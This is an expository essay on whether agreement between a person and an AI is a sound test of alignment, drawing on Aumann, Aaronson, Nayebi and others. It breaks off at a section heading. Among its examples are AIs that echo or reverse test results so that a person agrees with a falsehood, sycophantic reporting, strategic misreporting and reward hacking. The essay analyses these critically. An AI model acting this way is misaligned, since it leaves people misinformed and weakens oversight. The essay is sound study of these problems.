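# Belief agreement and belief correctness as criteria for AI alignment

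## What it means for beliefs to agree and to be correct

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems act in line with what people want. Researchers disagree about what makes a system aligned. One family of answers holds that an AI is aligned with the person it works with when the two end up believing nearly the same things about the task at hand. Nayebi (2025) formalizes this idea in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, requiring that, with high probability, the human and the AI come within a small margin of each other on every quantity they jointly estimate.

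An AI and a person can come to agree in several ways. The AI may tell the person what it has found, repeat the person's own opinion back, or persuade the person of something false. Only the first leaves the person better informed, so whether agreement is a good test of alignment depends on how agreement relates to truth. Economists, statisticians and computer scientists have developed a good deal of theory on that question, much of it without AI in mind, and the theory uses a small set of basic terms.

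### Beliefs as probabilities

Bayesian epistemology, the branch of philosophy that uses probability to study knowledge, treats belief as a matter of degree, whereas everyday speech treats it as all or nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* calls the strength of a belief a credence, and describes the field as the study of how credences ought to behave, including how they should change with the evidence. A credence of 1 means certainty that a claim is true, 0 means certainty that it is false, and 0.5 means judging the two equally likely.

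The state is the fact that a belief is about, such as whether a defendant is guilty or whether a bridge is unsafe. A person's prior is the probability they assign to each possible state before receiving a piece of evidence, and their posterior is the probability they assign afterwards. Bayes' rule is the formula for calculating the posterior from the prior. For a yes-or-no question, the posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the ratio between how likely the evidence is if the claim is true and how likely it is if the claim is false.

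Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, illustrates the rule with a disease that affects 0.1% of the population and a test that is ten times as likely to come up positive for people who have the disease as for people who don't. The prior odds are 1 to 999, and a positive result raises them to 10 to 999, a probability of about 1%. Although the evidence is fairly strong, the patient is still very probably healthy because the prior was so low. With a prior of 10%, the same result would give a probability of about 53%.

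So two people can apply the rule correctly to the same evidence and still disagree. Much of the theory rules this out by assuming a common prior, meaning the parties start from the same probabilities and differ only in the evidence they have seen. Nayebi calls this a very strong assumption for a human and an AI, since nobody can expect an AI to share a prior with every person on every task, and even two humans are unlikely to share one.

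The remaining terms describe who informs whom. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), a sender chooses what information to provide, and a receiver updates on it and then acts. With AI systems, the sender is usually the AI and the receiver is the human. The sender chooses a signal, which is the whole rule that fixes the probability of each possible message in each state, not a single message. Kamenica and Gentzkow use the model to study how far a sender can steer a receiver's action when the receiver knows the rule. Their leading example is a prosecutor who decides which forensic tests to order. The choice of tests determines how often guilty and innocent defendants will produce an incriminating result, and the judge, who knows which tests the prosecutor ordered, interprets each result accordingly. A receiver who is mistaken about the rule will misread the messages, however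 carefully she reasons.

### Agreement

Two probabilities agree when they differ by at most a small amount, usually written ε. If ε is 0.05, an estimate of 0.62 agrees with 0.65 but not with 0.70. Because the evidence varies from case to case, formal results also have to allow for occasional disagreement. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, requires the two parties' estimates to be within ε of each other with probability at least 1−δ, where δ is also small. Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, instead average over cases, requiring a quarter of the expected squared distance between the two estimates to be at most ε.

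Whether two beliefs count as close can depend on how distance is measured. Frongillo and his co-authors imagine one expert who puts the probability of a catastrophe at 10⁻¹⁰ and another who puts it at 10⁻². The squared distance between these probabilities is small, but the second expert considers the catastrophe a hundred million times likelier than the first does. A measure based on ratios is better for rare disasters, while squared distance works well enough for probabilities in the middle of the range.

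None of these definitions refers to the state of the world. Aaronson says explicitly that it is irrelevant to what he measures whether the parties' estimates match external reality, and he points out that two agents who both ignored their evidence and estimated 1/2 would agree before exchanging any messages. He therefore counts agreement as interesting only when the agents have made a good-faith effort to reason as Bayesians would. That condition is reasonable in a theorem about honest reasoners, but in a definition of alignment it would assume much of what one wants to establish about the AI.

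### Three senses of correctness

A belief held as a probability is rarely right or wrong outright. If a forecaster gives rain a 70% chance and the day stays dry, she has not made a false statement. Judging how correct such a belief is requires a measure, and three are in common use.

The first measure, the Brier score, compares a stated probability with what happened. Brier (1950) proposed it for the US Weather Bureau in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. The score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is coded as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it does not, and lower is better. Brier summed the squared differences for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so his scores run from 0 to 2. The version common today for yes-or-no questions gives half his figure and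 runs from 0 to 1.

The Brier score has a property that many natural alternatives lack. Neyman considers paying a forecaster in proportion to the probability she gave to the weather that actually occurred. If she believes the chances are 70% sun, 20% cloud and 10% rain, an honest forecast earns her 0.54 on average, and a false claim of certain sunshine earns 0.70. The scheme pays her to exaggerate. Under the Brier score she does best by stating what she believes, and a line of algebra shows why. If the probability of an event given the evidence is q and someone states p, the expected score is

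q(1−p)² + (1−q)p² = q(1−q) + (p−q)².

The first term on the right is the uncertainty that the evidence leaves, which no forecast can remove. The second is the added inaccuracy from stating anything other than q. Some philosophers have derived the same measure from general principles about inaccuracy; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* lists two derivations from 2010 that both single out the Brier score.

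Calibration, the second sense, applies to a track record and not to a single belief. Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* defines a forecaster as well calibrated if rain falls on 30% of the days to which he gives a 30% chance, and likewise for every other probability he states. Forecasters often treat this as a minimum standard, and it is a low one, since Dawid notes that someone who always states the long-run frequency of rain will meet it without distinguishing one day from another. Brier printed real forecasts for ten days, three of which had rain. Stating 0.3 every day would have been perfectly calibrated over those days and would have scored 0.21 on the 0-to-1 scale, where lower is better. The actual forecasts, which did distinguish wet days from dry ones, scored about 0.095.

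The third sense compares a belief with the best one the available evidence could support. The pooled belief is the probability that both parties would hold if they shared everything they had seen, and Frongillo and colleagues call an estimate accurate when it is close to the pooled belief. An example from Neyman shows that the pooled belief is not just an average. Two people want to know whether tomorrow's toss of a coin will land heads. They consider every bias of the coin equally likely, so both start at 1/2. Each then sees one toss land heads and moves to 2/3. The pooled belief is also 2/3 if they watched the same toss, but it is 3/4 if they watched different tosses, because together they have seen two heads. The two people agree exactly in both cases, so their agreement does not show whether they watched the same toss.

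Frongillo and colleagues sometimes call the pooled belief the "truth" because the parties cannot hope to do better with the evidence they have, but the pooled belief can still be wrong. If q is the pooled belief, the algebra above shows that a person's expected squared error equals the pooled belief's expected squared error plus the squared distance between the two beliefs.

### An AI, a test and a bridge

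Suppose an AI sees the result of a safety test that flags 90% of unsafe bridges and clears 90% of safe ones. Before the test, the AI and a human engineer both assign a 50% probability to a particular bridge being unsafe. The result is "unsafe", so by Bayes' rule the AI's posterior is 90%. The engineer has no evidence of her own, so the pooled belief is also 90%.

The AI can now tell the engineer the result, repeat her own 50% estimate, or tell her the opposite result. Suppose she believes the AI in each case.

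| What the AI does | Engineer's belief that the bridge is unsafe | Distance from the AI's stated view | Distance from the pooled belief | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the result | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Echoes her 50% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Reports the opposite | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.73 |

The engineer agrees perfectly with the AI's stated view in every row, but her expected error rises eightfold from the first row to the last. In the formula, the uncertainty that a 90% reliable test leaves contributes 0.09 to every score. The echo adds 0.4² = 0.16 to that, and the reversal adds 0.8² = 0.64.

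These are expected scores, and the score for a single bridge can be misleading. One time in ten, the bridge is safe despite the reading. The engineer who heard the truth then scores 0.81 and the one who heard the opposite scores 0.01, so the false report seems to have been more helpful.

Calibration groups these cases differently, and someone who checked only the engineer's calibration would pass an AI that withheld every test result from her. Suppose there are many such bridges, half of them unsafe. If the AI always reports the result, she is well calibrated, since nine in ten of the bridges she puts at 0.9 are unsafe. She is also well calibrated if the AI always echoes, because she says 50% every time and half the bridges are unsafe. She is poorly calibrated only if the AI always reverses the result.

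The engineer could also correct for the reversal if she knew about it, but not for the echo. If she knew that the AI always reported the opposite, she would read "safe" as "unsafe" and arrive at 0.9, so the harm comes entirely from her misunderstanding of the signal. Knowing that the AI always echoes would not help her, because the message is the same whatever the test shows.

### What an AI states and what it believes

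An obvious repair for the bridge example is to ask whether the engineer agrees with what the AI believes, rather than with what it states. The AI's posterior is 0.9 in all three cases, so her distance from it is 0 when the AI reports, 0.4 when it echoes and 0.8 when it reverses. The two bad cases therefore no longer pass.

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt et al., 2021) calls an AI honest if it states only what it believes, truthful if it states only what is true, and undeluded if it believes only what is true. In these terms, the repair adds honesty to agreement, which creates two difficulties.

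One difficulty is finding out what an AI believes, or whether the word "belief" applies to it at all. Evans and colleagues suggest that a good method would ascribe beliefs that predict the system's behaviour where it acts competently and that correspond to the computations behind that behaviour. They doubt that anyone can do this for an arbitrary system. A large system may have no single place where its beliefs can be found. They compare it to a company whose spokesperson sincerely tells the public something her colleagues know is false. The company has arguably lied, even though the spokesperson has not.

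The other difficulty is that an AI's beliefs may be wrong, even if we can inspect them. Suppose an installer crossed two wires in the bridge tester, so it now flags 90% of safe bridges and clears 90% of unsafe ones, and nobody knows. The tester reads "unsafe". The AI assigns a 0.9 probability to the bridge being unsafe and says so, and the engineer believes it. Her belief matches both what the AI states and what it believes, and nobody has deceived anyone. But the bridge has only a 10% chance of being unsafe, and her expected Brier score is 0.73, the same as when the AI reported the opposite of a working tester's result. If the tester gave random readings instead, she would score 0.41, still worse than the 0.25 she would have had without the AI.

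This is shared honest error, and the pooled belief does not expose it either. If the two parties shared all their evidence, they would still compute 0.9, because both assume the wrong error rates. The error can be detected only from outcomes, once enough of the bridges rated 0.9 turn out to be sound. Such errors are not always accidental. Evans and colleagues warn that if training rewards an AI both for honesty and for stating some convenient falsehood, it can satisfy both demands by coming to believe the falsehood.

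### Four criteria

Under the agreement criterion, an AI is aligned when its beliefs are close to the human's. The other three criteria concern an AI's influence on a person's beliefs. Under the correctness criterion, this influence is acceptable when it brings the beliefs closer to the truth. Under the decision criterion, it is acceptable when the person then makes better decisions by their own goals. Under the process criterion, it is acceptable when it works by legitimate means, whatever belief results, so defenders of this criterion must explain what separates legitimate persuasion from manipulation.

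## The case for defining alignment as agreement

The agreement criterion takes less information to apply than the correctness criterion, because an evaluator only has to compare two estimates. To check whether an AI has moved someone closer to the truth, the evaluator has to know the truth or wait to find it out. For many questions in alignment, neither is possible. Nobody has an answer key for whether a reply was harmful or a ten-year plan was wise, and as AI systems become more capable, human experts will be able to grade them on fewer questions.

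Agreement also requires comparing the AI's beliefs with a person's. An AI that aimed only at what it judged to be true could override everyone who disagreed. Under the agreement criterion, an AI that reaches a surprising conclusion has not succeeded until the person shares it, so it must either explain the conclusion or revise it.

The two parties can also check for agreement themselves by talking. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) studies conversations between a predictive model and a person such as a doctor. It defines agreement so that each side can test for it alone, using its own prediction and the other side's latest message.

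A theorem from economics also supports this view. It shows that honest, rational parties who start from the same prior cannot keep disagreeing once they know each other's opinions. If a person and an AI keep disagreeing, one of them is reasoning badly or reporting dishonestly, or they started from different priors. A developer would want to know about any of these.

### Aumann's theorem

Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two rational people with a common prior cannot "agree to disagree". Suppose Alice's probability for some claim is p and Bob's is q, and that these numbers are common knowledge, meaning that both know them, both know that both know them, and so on. Then p must equal q, even if neither knows what evidence the other has seen.

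The proof starts with the set of all situations that remain possible given what is common knowledge. Alice's probability for the claim is p in every one of them, so the claim's probability across the set, which is an average of her probabilities, is also p. The same reasoning applied to Bob gives q. Because the two share a prior, they must assign the claim the same probability across the set, so p and q are equal.

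A small example from Aaronson shows how people can reach agreement by sharing their estimates. Alice and Bob each privately see the result of a separate fair coin toss, worth 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and both want to estimate two-thirds of Alice's result plus one-third of Bob's. Alice sees heads and estimates 5/6, while Bob sees tails and estimates 1/3. When Alice announces her estimate, Bob can work out that she saw heads, and he moves to 2/3. Alice stays at 5/6 until Bob announces his new estimate. She then works out that he saw tails and also moves to 2/3.

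Real arguments seldom go as they would between Bayesians with a common prior. Aaronson imagines that Bob gives a 5% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 and Alice gives 90%. If both are Bayesians with a common prior, Alice should expect Bob's estimate to be 90% on average once he has heard hers. It might be 85% or 95%, depending on what else he knows, but she has no reason to expect him to move only partway toward her estimate.

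### How many messages agreement takes

Aumann's theorem does not specify how long two people must talk before they agree. John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that two people who take turns announcing their current estimates will eventually agree exactly, provided the number of possible states is finite. Aaronson found that approximate agreement need not take extremely long, since at most 1/(δε²) messages are needed to bring the two estimates within ε of each other with probability at least 1−δ.

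The proof tracks the average square of the latest estimate over all the situations the common prior allows. When Bob hears Alice's estimate, he bases his new estimate on his own evidence and everything hers reveals. The average square of his estimate therefore exceeds the average square of hers by exactly the average squared gap between them. As long as the two estimates differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, the average squared gap is more than δε², so each message that fails to produce agreement raises the average square by more than δε². Estimates lie between 0 and 1, so the average square cannot exceed 1, and at most 1/(δε²) messages can fail to produce agreement.

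Agreeing within 0.25 with 75% probability thus takes at most 64 messages, and agreeing within 0.1 with 90% probability takes at most 1,000. These limits are the same however much the two people know. Aaronson proves a bound of the same order for people who, instead of sending precise numbers, say only whether their estimate is "high", "medium" or "low" relative to that of an imaginary listener who has heard the whole conversation but has no private evidence.

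The probability in this guarantee comes from the parties' shared prior, which may be wrong about the world. Aaronson therefore takes the result to show that both parties enter the conversation expecting to agree. Neyman points out that agreement does not establish whether their estimate is accurate.

Agreement can also be temporary. Aaronson's bound covers the first time the parties agree, and he notes that they might come close to agreement for many rounds and then disagree violently. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) introduces a stricter standard, lasting agreement, which the parties reach only when no further exchange could change what they report. One pair of matching answers from a person and an AI is weak evidence that they have reached lasting agreement.

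### Nayebi's framework

Aaronson is reluctant to give up the assumption of a common prior, even though it is a strong one. He reasons that if two people have different priors, something must have caused the difference, such as their schooling. Before that influence took effect they had the same prior, so they really differ only in experience. This argument is already strained for two humans, since it leads back to their genes, and a person and a language model have no shared starting point to trace back to.

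Nayebi drops the assumption. He presented the framework in February 2025 and developed it in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026), published in the proceedings of AAAI, a major AI conference.

The framework starts with M tasks that the parties have to agree about. Nayebi's examples are helpfulness, harmlessness, honesty, refusal and privacy, so M would be 5. Each task j has a finite number of possible states, at most D, and a function f_j that gives each state a score between 0 and 1. For harmlessness, a state might be a user's request and everything the AI did in response, and the score would measure how harmless the result was.

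There are N agents, some human and some AI, each with its own prior over the states. The prior distance, ν, measures how far two agents would have to change their beliefs to share a prior, and it is 0 only if they already do. Each agent can tell some states apart but not others, and knows how the other agents' knowledge depends on the state. The agents broadcast the score they expect, given what they know, as a number between 0 and 1. Everyone who hears a message rules out the states in which the speaker would have sent a different one.

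After the conversation, the agents count as aligned if, for every task j and every pair of agents i and k,

Pr( |E_i[f_j] − E_k[f_j]| ≤ ε_j ) > 1 − δ_j,

where E_i[f_j] is the score that agent i now expects. Nayebi calls this ⟨M,N,ε,δ⟩-agreement.

Rational agents with unlimited computing power can always reach it. For each task, they first exchange messages until their beliefs are compatible with some common prior, which an algorithm constructs and all of them adopt. They then follow Aaronson's procedure. For all the tasks together, this takes on the order of

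MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)

messages. The first term is the price of starting without a common prior, and it is a steep one. Aaronson's bound does not depend on the number of states, but this one grows in proportion to it. If 30 yes-or-no facts describe a situation, D is already about a billion.

### The cost of agreement

Nayebi also proves lower bounds, which say how much communication or time the agents need in the worst case, however well they cooperate.

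| Agents | Method of communication | Needed in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited computing power | Any | Order of MN² log(1/ε) bits |
| Unlimited computing power | Agents build a common prior first, and each bit has only a limited effect on beliefs | Order of MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)) bits |
| Limited computing power | Agents estimate one another's views by sampling | Order of MTe^D time, where T is the time for every agent to draw one sample |

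The first row is the most general. Even perfect reasoners need more communication as the list of values grows. If every state required its own objective, M would be as large as D. Nayebi concludes that nobody can feasibly align an AI to "all human values", and that developers should choose a short list of values that people can agree on.

Limited computing power makes agreement much harder. Agents with this limit cannot calculate an expected score exactly, so they estimate it by drawing sample states and scoring them. Nayebi considers two agents who already share a prior, have one task, and need only agree within 0.5 half the time. If their conversation must also be hard to tell from one between perfect Bayesians, his upper bound on the number of steps has about 19 trillion digits, while the number of atoms in the universe has about 80. The bound is for one particular method, so a better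 method might need far fewer steps.

The last row of the table shows that every sampling method needs exponentially many samples in some cases. Suppose two agents' priors differ only about one rare state, to which they give a probability of around e^(−D). An agent drawing random samples can't detect the disagreement until that state turns up, which takes about e^D samples. The rare state might be one in which the AI does great harm. Nayebi infers that reward hacking, in which an AI scores well on its stated objective in ways its designers did not intend, is inevitable somewhere in a large enough state space. He recommends that developers concentrate on the states that matter most for safety. His claim that reward hacking is inevitable goes further than the theorem, which establishes only that sampling can miss a disagreement. Whether an AI exploits that disagreement depends on its training.

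These results complicate the claim that people can check agreement by conversation. They can do so for a single question, but it is harder to check agreement across everything a capable AI might encounter.

### Debate and cooperative learning as special cases

One argument for the framework is that it covers earlier alignment proposals. In AI safety via debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AIs argue against each other in front of a human judge. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016, a human and a robot work towards the same reward, but only the human knows what it is. In a June 2026 talk with the same title as the proceedings paper, Nayebi identifies four ideas behind both proposals: reasoning in rounds, mutual updating, common knowledge, and convergence within a shared framework.

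He recovers the older models by adding back assumptions that his own leaves out. With one task, two agents, a common prior and no tolerance for error, his condition becomes Aumann's. Allowing small errors gives Aaronson's version. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning also has one task, two agents and a common prior, and it assumes that only the current state matters, not the history behind it. Debate does not assume a common prior, but it has a single task and requires exact agreement with a judge who is correct and unbiased.

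Nayebi's framework shares with debate the structure of the exchange and the point at which it ends, but not the incentives. In debate, each AI tries to win, and the designers hope that each will expose the other's falsehoods. Nobody in Nayebi's framework gains anything by lying, so no opponent is needed to catch lies. His bounds may well apply to debate, but they do not address the problem that debate was meant to solve, which is how to get the truth from an AI that puts winning ahead of honesty.

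### Safety relative to the human

The 2025 and 2026 versions define agreement the same way but emphasize different things. The 2025 version is mainly about when alignment is achievable and what would make an AI "sufficiently safe". The 2026 proceedings version is more about limits. It adds the second and third lower bounds in the table, a detailed comparison with earlier frameworks, and the conclusions about reward hacking. It leaves out a passage in which Nayebi defends agreement as a standard of safety.

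In that passage, Nayebi argues for a "relative" notion of safety, in which an AI is safe relative to the people it aligns with rather than by a standard independent of them. This view has some merit, because one patient will accept a risky treatment that another would refuse, and an AI that enforced a single absolute standard on both would have to get that standard from someone.

One worry is that the parties might agree on something bad, particularly if the AI led the person there. Nayebi replies that the AI is aligning to a function that the human already "internally prefers". In the mathematics, this function, f_j, is fixed before the conversation begins, so messages can change what the agents expect the score to be but not which outcomes score well.

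### Faithful messages and a fixed target

A fixed function protects a person's values from the AI, but not her beliefs. Suppose a patient is deciding whether to have an operation. The states are the ways it could turn out, and f scores each of them by how much she would want it. If an AI falsely tells her that the operation carries little risk, f stays the same, but the score she expects goes up. The condition compares expected scores, so she now agrees with an AI that states the same high figure.

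Nayebi's framework rules this out by assuming that messages are faithful. Each message is the sender's true expectation, with some random noise added when computing power is limited. He suggests that noise can represent obfuscated intent, but the noise in his theorem is too small and too symmetric for that. Its width is at most a twentieth of ε, so if ε is 0.1, a message is off by no more than 0.005. An AI that wanted to mislead someone would bias its reports in one direction, by as much as it needed to.

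The proceedings version acknowledges that its model leaves out strategic misreporting, and Nayebi argues that such misreporting could only make alignment harder. In the talk, he states the principle that people should avoid in practice whatever is already inefficient for cooperative and perfectly rational agents. This argument is a reasonable defense of the lower bounds, since dishonesty is unlikely to help agents bring their real expectations together. It is a weaker defense of agreement as a definition of alignment, because an AI can match a person's stated estimate just by echoing it, as in the bridge example.

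Using the human as the reference point is also an assumption, because the condition treats all agents alike. It holds whether the AI adopts the human's estimate or the human adopts the AI's, so it is fully met when a person has learned to defer to the AI on everything. Even in Nayebi's own procedure, the humans adopt the constructed prior along with the other agents.

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) drops the assumption of honesty. Each AI commits to a conversation rule, truthful or not, that determines how likely it is to send each possible message given its information and the conversation so far. The person learns about the rule indirectly, from knowing which product she is using and how it has answered in the past. The rule is much like a signal in Bayesian persuasion, extended over several rounds.

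### Agreement between calibrated parties

Collina and colleagues relax a different assumption, that both parties are perfect Bayesians. Their leading example is a doctor working with a model that has learned from far more patients than she will ever see. She has information that the model lacks, such as how a patient reacts to touch. Each day, the two take turns stating predictions about a new case until they agree, and then both learn the outcome.

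The authors require conversation calibration instead of full rationality. For the model, this means that on the days when the doctor said 40% in one round and the model replied with 60% in the next, the outcome must have occurred 60% of the time. The same must hold for every other pair of numbers and every round. The doctor's replies must meet the matching condition. Bayesians with a correct prior meet it automatically. Conversation calibration is much easier to satisfy than full rationality because it involves only the two latest messages, not the whole conversation.

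This weaker condition is enough to prove Aaronson's result. Over a long enough run, on all but a fraction δ of days, the doctor's and the model's predictions come within ε of each other in at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds. Their final predictions on those days also have a lower squared error than either party's first predictions. With n parties, the limit becomes 2n/(ε²δ) rounds, provided one of them is calibrated with each of the others.

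In another version, each party names only the treatment it would choose, so the doctor does not have to state probabilities. They agree when each considers the other's choice to be within ε of the best. The limit is then 1/(εδ) rounds, which is 100 instead of 1,000 when ε and δ are both 0.1.

But agreement on actions can be shallow. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) constructs a task in which two agents hold alternate pieces of a chain of evidence. If they exchange only their preferred actions, every message repeats the first, so they agree immediately but learn almost nothing from each other. When they exchange exact probabilities instead, each message passes on one more piece of the chain.

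Collina and colleagues give an efficient method for converting any predictive model into one that is guaranteed to be approximately conversation-calibrated with whomever it talks to. They still have to assume that the human is calibrated. Language models are not reliably calibrated by default either. Shi and colleagues had pairs of models solve mazes that each model could see only part of. The models often did no better when they stated probabilities than when they named a move, but correcting the probabilities for calibration consistently improved their decisions.

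The authors also analyze a speaker who is both badly calibrated and sycophantic, meaning that its reports lean towards whatever its partner has just said. If the speaker's honest probability is p and its partner's last report was r, it reports

1/2 + c(p − 1/2) + λ(r − 1/2).

Here c measures how confident the speaker sounds, and λ measures how strongly it shifts its report towards its partner's. With c = 0.8 and λ = 0.4, a speaker who believes 0.8 and has just heard its partner report 0.2 will report 0.62. A listener who has seen enough past cases can learn which belief each pair of reports corresponds to, and so recover the original 0.8. If c is zero, however, no correction can recover the speaker's own evidence, because it has no effect on the report.

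Requiring calibration weakens one argument for the agreement criterion, that it needs no outside judge of truth. The doctor and the model can be calibrated only with respect to outcomes, and Shi and colleagues likewise train their correction on the right answers. A hospital usually finds out whether a patient had the disease. But no one later determines whether a reply was harmful or a plan was wise, so neither party has a record for checking the other's calibration on those questions.

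## When honest agreement is accurate and when it is not

Suppose a person and an AI are perfect Bayesians who share a correct prior and report exactly what they believe. They can still agree on an estimate far from the pooled belief, which is the probability they would reach by sharing all their evidence. Whether this happens depends on how their evidence combines.

### Two coins

Alice and Bob each toss a fair coin in private, and they want to know whether the two results differ. Alice sees heads. Bob's coin is as likely to show heads as tails, so she puts the probability at 50%. She would have said the same after seeing tails, and Bob says 50% whatever he sees. They agree at once, but neither learns anything from the other's estimate, so repeating their estimates would not change them. If either had told the other the result of their own toss, the other would have known the answer. The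 pooled belief, based on both results, is always 0 or 1 and has a Brier score of 0. The estimate they agree on scores 0.25, which is no better than someone could do without seeing either coin.

Kong and Schoenebeck (2022), in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*, call this a false consensus. It is also a lasting agreement.

Suppose a patient takes one of two common drugs, and her genes make one of them dangerous for her. Her doctor knows only which drug she takes, and an AI that has read her genetic test knows only which drug is dangerous. If every combination is equally likely, both put the chance that she is taking the dangerous one at 50%, and a reviewer would see that they agree.

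On average, exchanging estimates can only improve Bayesians' accuracy, as Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Collaborative Prediction*. But the improvement may stop long before the parties have used all the information they have.

### How often false consensus arises

*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) proved that an honest exchange of estimates ends in agreement, but also showed that the final estimate may differ from the one the parties would reach by sharing their evidence directly. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis considered such cases rare, because for a prior drawn at random, the parties reach the shared-evidence estimate in one step with probability 1. Under almost any prior, each possible piece of evidence leads to a slightly different estimate, so an exact estimate reveals the evidence behind it.

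Suppose Bob's coin lands heads 51% of the time, and both he and Alice know this. Alice puts the probability that their results differ at 49% if she saw heads and at 51% if she saw tails. Bob can therefore work out her result from her estimate and tell whether it differs from his own.

This works only with exact numbers. If Alice rounds to the nearest five percentage points, or says "about even", Bob learns nothing. Her estimate is also within 0.01 of Bob's before she says anything, so if they stopped talking once they were that close, they would never exchange estimates at all. Nayebi's condition and others like it allow a margin of this kind, so the rarity of exact false consensus does little to support them.

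An observer may also find it hard to tell whether an agreement is final. In *Rational Dialogues*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) construct a conversation in which two Bayesians each say 1/4 twice and then both move to 3/4, the belief they would have held from the start had they pooled their information. Each repetition of 1/4 is informative because it rules out situations in which the speaker would have been certain. They also prove that any finite series of estimates could come from a rational conversation, provided that whenever one party claims certainty, the other immediately agrees. A person and an AI who have given the same number several times may therefore still have a lot to learn from each other.

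### Substitutes and complements

The two coins are complements because Alice's result has no value on its own but settles the question for someone who has seen Bob's. Two pieces of evidence are substitutes if each is less valuable to someone who already has the other, as when two people watch the same toss. Value here means the reduction in expected squared error.

Agreement can be inaccurate even when Alice's evidence is worth no more to Bob than to someone who knows nothing, a condition economists call weak substitutes. Frongillo and colleagues show this with an example in which Alice and Bob both see a third coin and each also receives a private bit, 0 or 1. Their bits match 90% of the time if the coin lands heads and differ 90% of the time if it lands tails. The question is again whether the bits differ.

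Both parties estimate 10% after heads and 90% after tails. They always agree before communicating and learn nothing from each other's estimates, even though pooling their information would always give a belief of 0% or 100%.

The example satisfies weak substitutes because Alice's evidence reduces expected squared error more for someone with no evidence than it does for Bob. It would take the person with no evidence from 0.25 to 0.09, a reduction of 0.16, and Bob from 0.09 to 0, a reduction of 0.09. But the 0.16 comes entirely from the third coin, which Bob has also seen. Once everyone knows how that coin landed, Alice's private bit would not reduce an outsider's expected squared error at all, but would still reduce Bob's by 0.09. The example is then the two-coin puzzle with different odds.

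### When agreement implies accuracy

Frongillo and his co-authors therefore require the condition to hold however far the conversation has narrowed things down. Imagine an outsider who knows the prior and hears every message but has no private evidence. At any point, the outsider has narrowed Alice's evidence down to some set of possibilities, S, and Bob's to another set, T. Within those sets, let L(x) be the expected squared error of someone who knows what the outsider knows and also knows x. The evidence satisfies "rectangle substitutes" if, for every S and T,

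L(Bob's evidence) − L(both) ≤ L(nothing more) − L(Alice's evidence).

The left side is the value of Alice's evidence to Bob, and the right side is its value to the outsider. In the third-coin example, the inequality fails when S and T contain only cases where the coin landed heads, because the left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.

Under this condition, agreement implies accuracy. If the expected squared distance between the two estimates is at most 4ε, then each estimate's expected squared distance from the pooled belief is at most 10ε^(1/3). This holds regardless of how the parties came to agree or how little they told each other.

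The proof divides the scale from 0 to 1 into short intervals and splits Alice's evidence into two parts: the interval that contains her estimate, and everything else she knows. The parties' estimates are usually close, so Bob can usually guess her interval from his own, and hearing it would barely change his mind. The rest of her evidence would barely move an outsider who knew her interval, because every estimate she could hold lies within it. Under the substitutes condition, that evidence would move Bob no more than it would move the outsider. Since neither part would move Bob far, he must already be close to the pooled belief. In the two-coin example, the argument fails at the substitutes condition, because learning whether Alice saw heads or tails would not move the outsider at all but would give Bob the answer.

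The cube root comes from a trade-off. Shorter intervals leave less for the rest of Alice's evidence to change, but they make the two estimates more likely to fall on opposite sides of a boundary. The resulting formula guarantees a typical error of 10 percentage points or less only if the parties agree to within a hundredth of a percentage point. If they instead exchange initial estimates once, rounded to the nearest percentage point, each ends up within about one percentage point of the pooled belief under the same condition.

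The theorem also holds for nearly all Bregman divergences other than squared distance, as long as the substitutes condition uses the same measure. Bregman divergences are error measures under which a forecaster does best by reporting her true expectation. One example is KL divergence, a ratio-based measure of the kind that suits forecasts of rare disasters.

The guarantee also weakens gradually if the evidence only roughly satisfies the condition. If the inequality fails by up to δ on average, the bound becomes 10ε^(1/3) + δ. In the two-coin example, the inequality fails by 0.25, and the squared distance between the agreed estimate and the pooled belief is also exactly 0.25, so the bound needs the δ term.

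It is unclear how often real evidence meets the condition. Neyman shows that a positive fraction of all possible information structures satisfies it, but that fraction could be small.

### Independent errors

Kong and Schoenebeck give a condition that is easier to recognize. They prove that false consensus cannot arise when the parties' evidence is independent given the outcome, meaning that someone who knew the outcome could learn nothing about one party's evidence from the other's. Two safety tests of a bridge meet this condition if they go wrong for unrelated reasons. The two coins do not meet it, because they are independent only until someone reveals whether they differ. After that, each coin's result determines the other's.

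The proof measures evidence by how many bits of uncertainty it removes. The parties are close to consensus if each one's private evidence would remove at most ε bits, on average, for an outsider who had heard the conversation. When evidence is independent given the outcome, several people's combined evidence removes at most the sum of what each person's evidence removes alone. So if n people are close to consensus, the conversation has left out at most nε bits. For complements such as the two coins, the inequality is reversed, and facts that are uninformative separately can be decisive together. According to Neyman, independence given the outcome is a special case of rectangle substitutes when error is measured with logarithms.

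Both theorems concern agreement averaged over all cases, so neither applies to a single pair of matching answers. Suppose Alice and Bob each run a separate 90% reliable test on a bridge that has a 50% chance of being unsafe, and both tests read "unsafe". Each then puts the chance that the bridge is unsafe at 90%, but the two results together make it 81/82, almost 99%. The average also includes the 18% of cases in which the tests conflict and the estimates are 80 points apart. If Alice and Bob tell each other their estimates, they pool everything they know, and both move to about 99% when the tests both read "unsafe" and to 50% when they conflict.

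### Evidence that adds up

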